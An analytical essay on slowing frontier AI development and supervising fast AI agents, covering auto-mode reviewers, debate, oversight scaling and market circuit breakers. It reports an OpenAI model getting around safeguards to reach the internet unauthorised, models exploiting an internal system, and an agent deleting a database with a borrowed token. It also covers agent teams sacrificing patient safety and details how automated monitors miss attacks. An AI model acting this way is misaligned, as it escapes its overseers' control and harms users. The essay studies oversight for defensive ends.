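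The two proposals would fail in different ways. A waiting period can end before anyone knows whether the model is safe. OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for more than two months before the company noticed, so a 60-day wait might have ended before anyone found the problem. A threshold has no deadline, but companies would have a strong reason to produce whatever evidence satisfies it, which would make the evidence a proxy for safety.

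### What a waiting period changes

To see what effect a wait can have, suppose building a new model takes 120 days with today's tools, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company starts using it. During the wait, researchers keep using the older models.

| Wait before a new model helps | Fifth model finished | Time since the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| None | day 233 | 7.5 days |
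| 14 days | day 261 | 14.5 days |
| 75 days | day 345 | 30 days |

Without a wait, each model takes half as long as the one before, and in this idealised case the company would build an unlimited number of models before day 240. Real research would hit other limits first, such as the supply of chips. Any fixed wait prevents this runaway growth, because no model can contribute to research until the wait is over. Development still accelerates, but more slowly.

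The wait also helps evaluators less than it seems to. With a 75-day wait, the company finishes its fifth model while the third and fourth are still under review, so evaluators have three models to examine at once. Their queue grows just as it does for the reviewer of the ten agents. To keep it short, the law would have to limit how many models a company may have under review, or require more evaluators as development speeds up.

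A fixed waiting period suits slow institutions in one respect, because it starts without any official having to decide anything. Blocking training would demand more of officials, who would have to understand the danger, make their case and perhaps defend it in court before the company goes ahead.

Anthropic has tried slowing its AI development on a small scale. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a company can do useful work during a delay.

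### Capture, liability and rivals who don't wait

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and was the White House's AI chief until March 2026, called the November plan "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen report. The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Large companies can pay for audits and embedded evaluators far more easily than start-ups can.

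Amodei's wording gives the charge some support. In September he recommended coordination partly because it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company has to wait, the leaders stay in the lead, and Anthropic is one of them. But he also opposes some things an incumbent would be expected to want. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which leaves states free to impose stricter rules. He also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Self-interest wouldn't make the danger less real, but it would be a reason to keep the companies from choosing their own evaluators or writing the details of the law.

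Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this question of authority in September. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself, especially under the direction of a company that was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. The November plan partly addresses his objection because it proposes legislation, but until a law exists, Anthropic decides for itself how long to wait.

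Sacks instead told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that they could slow down by themselves, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He rejected any exemption from competition law, which he thought would let them "form a cartel", and preferred product liability to a system of approvals. He also questioned the independence of METR, one of the outside evaluators. In an interview covered in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

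Liability doesn't require a regulator to understand the technology in advance, and it leaves companies free to find the cheapest way to be safe. But courts award damages after the harm, usually years later, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Amodei wants liability in addition to regulation. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic for being too reckless, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

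Anthropic hopes to lead the industry towards better practices by staying at or near the front. Mowshowitz's main objection, which comes from the opposite side to Sacks's, is that this encourages other companies to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

The advice to slow down voluntarily also faces the problem the July letter describes. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the experiments on reward models, commented there that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In the calculation above, a company that waits 75 days on its own finishes its fifth model 112 days after a rival that doesn't wait. With a 14-day wait, it finishes only 28 days after the rival. Anthropic recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone and adopted 14 for itself, as one would expect of a company that takes the risk seriously and has competitors and shareholders.

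Voluntary restraint has some value. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. But a company that slows down after a scare can speed up again when a rival catches up. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

An American law would still not bind a laboratory in China. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips, which might keep the American lead large enough to allow a wait. Any agreement would need a way to verify that both sides were keeping it. A wait is particularly hard to verify, because a company can use a new model in its own research without releasing anything outsiders would notice. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification, and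 compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Neither country has yet agreed to admit the other's evaluators to its laboratories.

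## Automated reviewers that keep pace with agents

A 60-day wait gives evaluators time to study a new model, but it doesn't help the person who supervises ten agents taking 7,200 actions an hour. That person needs a filter as fast as the agents, and the obvious candidate is another AI model. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, developers now typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them.

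An automated reviewer like this can keep up with an agent, though it can still make mistakes. It can keep up because a verdict is shorter than the command it judges and a company can run as many copies of the reviewer as it needs.

### How Claude Code checks an action

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of auto mode, the reviewer that stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the 1,053-tester experiment. In the design it described in March 2026, most actions never reach the reviewing model. Fixed rules let the agent read files, search and plan, because these actions change nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the user's project, where version control (a record of every change) lets people check the edits later. Auto mode keeps the user's narrow standing rules but suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.

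Everything else goes to the reviewer, including other commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the March version, the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked in two stages. It first gave a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. For the few actions it flagged, it then received the same material again and reasoned through the case before deciding.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. This addresses one weakness of approval gates, which is that a harmless-sounding description can win approval for a harmful action. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider may have planted instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The reviewer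 got worse at catching overreaching actions when Anthropic tried including the explanations and contents.

The reviewer has instructions to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks, and to assume an action is unauthorised unless the user has approved it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or weakening security. One rule applies when an agent gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials. PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file after a similar error, so a reviewer like this might have stopped it before it deleted the database.

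A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### What the second stage costs

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. A false alarm is a harmless action that it blocked, and a miss is a dangerous one that it let through.

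| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions that get through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one in a thousand of the ten-agent company's actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would raise 611 false alarms an hour and miss a dangerous action about every two hours. Both stages together would raise 29 false alarms an hour and miss a dangerous action about every 49 minutes. Turan's simulation penalizes a missed dangerous action 50 times as heavily as a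 false alarm. With those penalties, the second stage is worth having if fewer than about one action in 65 is dangerous.

False alarms also determine how often a person has to step in. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that acts every five seconds would collect twenty false alarms in about seven hours. With ten agents in long sessions, a person would be interrupted roughly every 40 minutes, instead of reviewing 58 irreversible actions an hour. The user would then be back at an ordinary approval prompt, where Anthropic's testers did badly. But someone who knows the software has just blocked several actions has reason to expect danger and may look harder. Anthropic doesn't report how well people judge these cases.

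The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so with sampling error alone the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. Overreaching actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the reviewer may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer might take this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

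These are mistakes about what the user wanted, which a user at the keyboard knows better than any model. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and recommends it to people who would otherwise have turned the prompts off.

### Outside tests and flagged sessions

By August, Anthropic had more evidence, including tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety start-up that spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of all the attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

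That figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. Apollo also held back a separate set of attacks. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it originally missed 12% of this set too, its new miss rate would be about 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. But the 7% shouldn't be read as an improvement on the 17% from March, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, whereas the 52 actions came from agents that were trying to help and went too far.

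Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. The test had 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for the reviewer because the models resisted nearly all attacks on their own, with only 0.09% succeeding without it. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review, a reduction of about two thirds.

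Results from real work would be more useful than any of these tests, but Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is hard to interpret. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where deleting rows from a live database scored 7. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

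The comparison is weakened both by users choosing their own mode and by measuring harmful sessions as a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total under manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode might attract more flags simply because its sessions run longer. The bias could also go the other way, and Anthropic doesn't give the total number of sessions in each mode, which would settle it. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

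Overall, the evidence supports using auto mode to replace prompts that people approve without reading, but it doesn't show that the reviewer is good enough for actions where a single miss would be a disaster.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Claude Code's reviewer has a fairly easy task because it can often recognise a dangerous command without being able to do the agent's work. Judging whether a long proof or a medical recommendation is correct is harder, because the person judging may know much less than the model that wrote it.

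Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* for this kind of situation in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a clever argument after the opponent points it out, rather than find it alone. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no opponent to challenge the invented evidence.

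Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested debate with language models in every role. Two debaters argued for opposing assigned answers over three rounds, reading each other's earlier statements, and a judge then chose an answer from the transcript. In tasks based on an article, the judge couldn't see the article. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges chose better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. If this holds for stronger models, a judge could stay useful even against very persuasive debaters. On the fourth set, capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

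Debate depends on the two models really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

Debate is also slow if the judge is a person. If each debater writes 200 tokens a round, the debate is 1,200 tokens long and takes nearly four minutes to read at the average adult speed, so one person could judge about 16 debates an hour. That might be enough for major decisions or for producing training ratings, but not for the 58 irreversible actions in the ten-agent example.

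### How large a gap can an overseer manage?

Engels and colleagues used debate as one of four games for measuring how oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger than its overseer. They borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. In their version, the overseer's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the overseer's rating in that role and H is its opponent's. An overseer rated equal to its opponent succeeds half the time, and one rated 400 points lower succeeds about 9% of the time.

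The researchers also took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena. For each game and role, they fitted a line showing how a model's rating in that role changes with its general rating. In principle, the line is flat while models are too weak to play at all, rises as they improve, and flattens again when further improvement no longer helps. A 400-point gap in general rating can therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

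| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

All four results are poor, and they get worse as the gap widens. Debate's result is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

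The percentages already assume the best use of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Suppose that for both roles each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game, and that an overseer is evenly matched with an opponent 400 general points above it. Checking that opponent directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each check succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, the smaller gaps make each check more likely to succeed, but the overall success rate falls to 56% because three checks now have to succeed.

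The risk adds up in the same way when the process is repeated. If each round of oversight has a 10% chance of failing, and one failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure drops below half after seven rounds. A company that needs one round for each new model would reach seven rounds in 21 months if it built a model every quarter, and in seven months if it built one every month.

The four games are simplified, and the researchers had to prompt the models to play the attacker. In the code game, for example, people could often have spotted the hidden flaws easily. The models are also old, so the exact percentages matter less than the differences between games. Greater general ability helped the overseer more than the attacker in Mafia and Wargames. It helped the attacker more in the code game, but mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, not because their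 flaws were harder to notice. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer has the advantage at equal ability and gains more than the attacker as both become more capable.

Claude Code's reviewer has some of that advantage, because it sees the user's request and the bare command and can refuse when in doubt. Most of the agents it checks also aren't trying to defeat it. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice, and that it had tuned the reviewer mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes. The low success rates in the games suggest that the reviewer could do poorly if agents did try to defeat it.

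### The reviewer's verdict is a proxy too

A verdict of "allow" is supposed to mean that the user would accept the action. But a reviewer can allow an action the user wouldn't accept, just as a person can click to approve one. This is most likely if developers train agents to earn the verdict, as happened with the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping the reviewer's verdicts out of training.

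Auto mode doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so an agent that conceals its intentions can still be blocked for what it does. Anthropic regards monitors that read reasoning as a useful complement, since they might catch an agent whose individual actions look harmless. But these monitors may be getting weaker. The AI Security Institute reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were declining in its pre-release tests.

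Agents can also exploit a proxy's errors without further training, by trying again after being blocked. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of the first three would succeed 43% of the time. Misses probably aren't independent, since a reviewer that correctly understands what the user wanted is likely to do so again. The limit on repeated blocks is still a sensible precaution.

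Users complain about false alarms immediately, but nobody is notified when the reviewer misses a dangerous action, so a company that responds only to complaints will gradually make its reviewer more lenient. In the example with one dangerous action in a thousand, about five out of six blocks would be false alarms, which would give users good reason to find the reviewer annoying. Gusto, which uses auto mode, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false alarms.

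### When agents check one another

A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions independently, about 3% get past both. If they miss the same ones, the second catches nothing more. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may well make the same mistakes, and they can also fail together for organisational reasons.

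In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. To see which goal the agents would sacrifice, the researchers had made the two incompatible, since catching 95% of the cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

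Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

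Review did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review each other, and sending everything to the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this closed the gap on the sepsis task, nor did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two models.

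Putting one agent in charge of safety helped most. This safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file, including other agents' work. Having a safety lead worked well on its own with three models and unevenly with two. It was more reliable when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Even with both measures, one model's teams scored 8 points lower than a single agent on the news task.

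The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to test the complete software on real data, discover that it was missing patients, and try to fix it once they knew. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on human bystanders. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task across the five models, but only 4 points higher among runs with similar testing, discovery and attempted repairs. This is a statistical association, and it relies on behaviours that another Claude model identified in the transcripts. The same explanation consistently fitted only one model on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, so the results may not hold for other companies' models.

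These teams failed partly because their reviews were too narrow. A reviewer can approve all eight pieces of a program without anyone running the whole thing. Auto mode has a similar limit, because its reviewer checks whether an action goes beyond what the user allowed, not whether the finished product is any good. An agent could stay within those limits and still build a program that misses sepsis patients. A company that relies on automated review still has to make a person or an agent responsible for the result and give them the power to change it.

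### Who checks the reviewer?

People can't recheck an automated reviewer's decisions as fast as it makes them. They can instead measure its error rate once for each version, because the reviewer applies the same model and instructions to every action until its developer changes them.

Reading random samples of actions is a poor way to measure how often an automated reviewer misses dangerous ones. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the reviewer misses 17% of those, it lets through fewer than two dangerous actions in every 10,000. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action and recognises half of the dangerous ones would need to read for nearly 100 hours to find one that the reviewer missed. Testing the reviewer on known dangerous actions takes far less time. About 1,350 examples would be enough to measure a miss rate of 17% to within two percentage points, and a person could check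 that they were all suitable in little more than 11 hours, at the same 30 seconds each.

Realistic examples are hard to get. Anthropic had only 52 because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice and record it. Artificial examples are plentiful, but the March reviewer missed only 5.7% of them, a third of its miss rate on the real ones. The two sets involved different kinds of danger. A company that tested only on the artificial set would have thought its reviewer was much safer than it was.

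Outsiders also have to trust a company's honesty and competence when it runs its own tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models whose behaviour departs from what people intended) is unlikely, partly because the company uses automated monitoring and blocking internally. The report considers such harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is unknown and pervasive. The lower confidence makes sense if the monitors run on similar models, because they might then share the problem they are supposed to detect. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude.

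METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the margin of safety will shrink as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

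METR's check also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its monitoring and did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced terms that give independent evaluators more access, and METR expects different terms to govern its future reviews.

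## Limiting pace and damage: rate caps, delays, automatic halts and undo

Even a good reviewer lets some dangerous actions through, but a company can still limit the damage. A cap on payments per hour limits losses even when nobody can tell a good payment from a bad one or everyone is asleep. Financial markets have long used such limits because trading programs became too fast for people to supervise years before AI agents existed.

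### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. The CFTC's page *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* dates their findings to 30 September, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary.

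Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company left the sale to a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, which used people as well as programs that took account of price, had taken the company more than five hours.

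The program in effect treated trading volume as a measure of how many buyers there were. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Meanwhile, the orders waiting to buy shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds. In 2015, US prosecutors also charged a British trader with manipulating the market, partly through large pre-crash orders that he planned to cancel.

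At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought back buyers. The price recovered even though the mutual fund's program kept selling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the rest over the next six minutes while prices climbed.

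Nobody could have investigated the fall during the five-second pause, and the rule didn't require it. It is hard to tell from one episode whether the pause caused the recovery. CME Group points out that futures stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such pause, kept falling. The company has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the regulators' staffs also cite the pause as evidence that halts can work.

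In the stock market, other automatic pauses made matters worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the risk, and many of these systems stopped at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors and how much their firms could lose. A significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Some switched to trading by hand, but could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they removed so many buyers and sellers that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

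### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting meant for the new software switched the old code on. The old code split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had moved the function that registered when an order was complete elsewhere in 2005, so the old code kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, at about 1,500 a second.

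People had several chances to intervene. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when volume was high. While searching for the cause, the technology team removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too.

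The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, which would have revealed the fault even if no one knew its cause.

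### Limits, price bands and halts

When Knight's system failed, an SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to block erroneous orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits, before they reached the market. Knight's staff had reviewed the company's controls and concluded that it complied. But they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

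In June 2010, regulators also approved trading halts for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The markets later added price bands, which prevent trades outside a permitted range but let trading continue within it.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts activity when it crosses a preset limit. US exchanges adopted one for the whole stock market in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the current version. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%.

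The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index crossed it one second after the market opened. Staff at the Chicago exchange still stopped futures trading by hand, after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

### Do halts calm markets?

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the four halts seemed to calm the market without causing harm, since prices quickly became less volatile after trading resumed. But the group was made up of exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms, so the industry was judging its own rules. Volatility might also have fallen without a halt. The Jamaica Observer's *The World Federation of Exchanges finds circuit breakers effective* reports that the exchanges'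 trade body reached similar conclusions and also found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

Other economists suspect a *magnet effect*, in which prices are drawn towards the limit as a halt gets closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this could happen. Investors can't sell during a halt, so some who expect one sell beforehand (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Their sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives others a reason to sell. Data on E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly fit the model, with volatility rising faster and faster as the market approached the limit. But a market that has just fallen 6% is probably turbulent for other reasons too, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of trading with and without a limit would be.

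In January 2016, China's market-wide circuit breaker, which had a 5% limit, halted trading on two of its first four days. China soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

By contrast, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found no magnet effect in 3,271 short interruptions on two European markets. Trading became less aggressive as prices neared the limit. The kind of halt may explain part of the disagreement, since a trader risks little by waiting out a brief interruption, but a longer, market-wide halt keeps everyone from exiting their positions.

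Chen recommends setting the limit relative to how much prices normally move. Limits on agents should likewise allow for normal variation in their activity. Suppose a company's agents make an average of ten legitimate refunds an hour, at random times. A rule that halts them after more than 15 refunds in an hour would halt them needlessly about one hour in 20. Raising the limit to 20 would cut this to about one hour in 630. A limit that is too tight can weaken the protection, because staff who keep seeing needless halts are likely to restart the agents without checking.

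Chen also thinks regulators should look for direct signs of malfunction as well as price falls. He saw no obvious signs of malfunction before the March 2020 halts, when investors had good reason to sell. In Knight's case, such a sign would have been orders that no customer had placed.

### Removing the reward for speed

Halts interrupt fast traders but don't reduce their incentive to be fast. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose changing the market so that tiny speed advantages are worth much less.

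Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, anyone still offering it at the old price loses money to whoever reaches the exchange first. A lead of a few thousandths of a second can be enough. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round-trip message time from 16 milliseconds to 13. For two securities that track the same index, Budish and colleagues found that the typical opportunity to profit from a price difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011. The profit per unit traded hardly changed, so traders had to be ever faster to make the same profit.

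In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills the successful ones at a single price. A trader who is 3 milliseconds faster than a rival benefits only if news arrives in the 3 milliseconds when the faster trader can still get an order into the current auction but the slower one can't. That happens 3% of the time with tenth-of-a-second intervals and 0.3% of the time with one-second intervals. Otherwise, both orders enter the same auction and the traders compete on price.

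A tenth of a second is too short to help a human supervisor, but longer intervals could help. If people use agents to buy concert tickets and the seller serves whoever comes first, users who approve each purchase by hand will get nothing, so they have a reason to switch approval off. If the seller instead collects requests for an hour and then draws lots, a user can take five minutes to approve a request made at the start without reducing their chance of getting a ticket. The seller would also have to stop people from entering under many names.

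### Calculating a rate cap

For an agent, a simple way to limit damage is to cap the number of actions it can take per minute. The cap follows from the exposure formula. Let B be the largest loss the company will accept from one fault, h the harm per wrong action, and T the time from the start of the fault until somebody stops it. If the agent takes r actions a minute and, in the worst case, all of them are wrong, the loss is r × h × T. To keep this within B, the company needs

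r ≤ B/(hT)

If the company can accept a loss of $10,000, each wrong action costs $50, and stopping the agent takes ten minutes, the cap is 10,000/(50 × 10) = 20 actions a minute.

The cap only needs to cover actions that can do this kind of harm, such as refunds, so the agents could still search and draft at full speed. The agents in the ten-agent company take 120 actions a minute between them, and a cap of 20 a minute on everything would slow them to a sixth of that.

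Other safeguards allow a higher cap. If each payment waits D minutes before it goes out, and staff can cancel everything that is waiting, only T − D minutes' worth of wrong payments get through. If the company can recover a share u of the money afterwards, the harm per wrong payment falls to h(1 − u). When D is less than T, the cap becomes

r ≤ B/(h(1 − u)(T − D))

| Safeguard added to the example | Change in the formula | Cap per minute |
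|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 |
| An alarm halves the time to stop the agent | T = 5 | 40 |
| The agent can't refund more than $10 at a time | h = 10 | 100 |
| Every payment waits eight minutes | T − D = 2 | 100 |
| The company recovers 90% of wrong payments | u = 0.9 | 200 |

T is the least reliable number here because it depends on people. The ten-minute figure is right only if somebody is watching. If a fault starts at night and nobody looks for eight hours, the cap has to be 25 refunds an hour. The company could avoid guessing T by giving its agents a fixed allowance. After B/h = 200 refunds, payments would stop until somebody had reviewed them, so the loss couldn't exceed $10,000 however late the reviewer arrived. But renewing the allowance is a form of approval, and people might start renewing it without reviewing the refunds.

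The company also has to choose what to count. Knight lost about $115 per unwanted trade. If it had been willing to lose $10 million and needed 45 minutes to stop the system, the formula would have allowed about 32 trades a second, which would have prevented 98% of the faulty trades. But Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, so a cap that low on all its trades would probably have stopped its normal business too. Capping only the trades that matched no customer's order would have avoided this problem.

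### Delays, permissions and staged release

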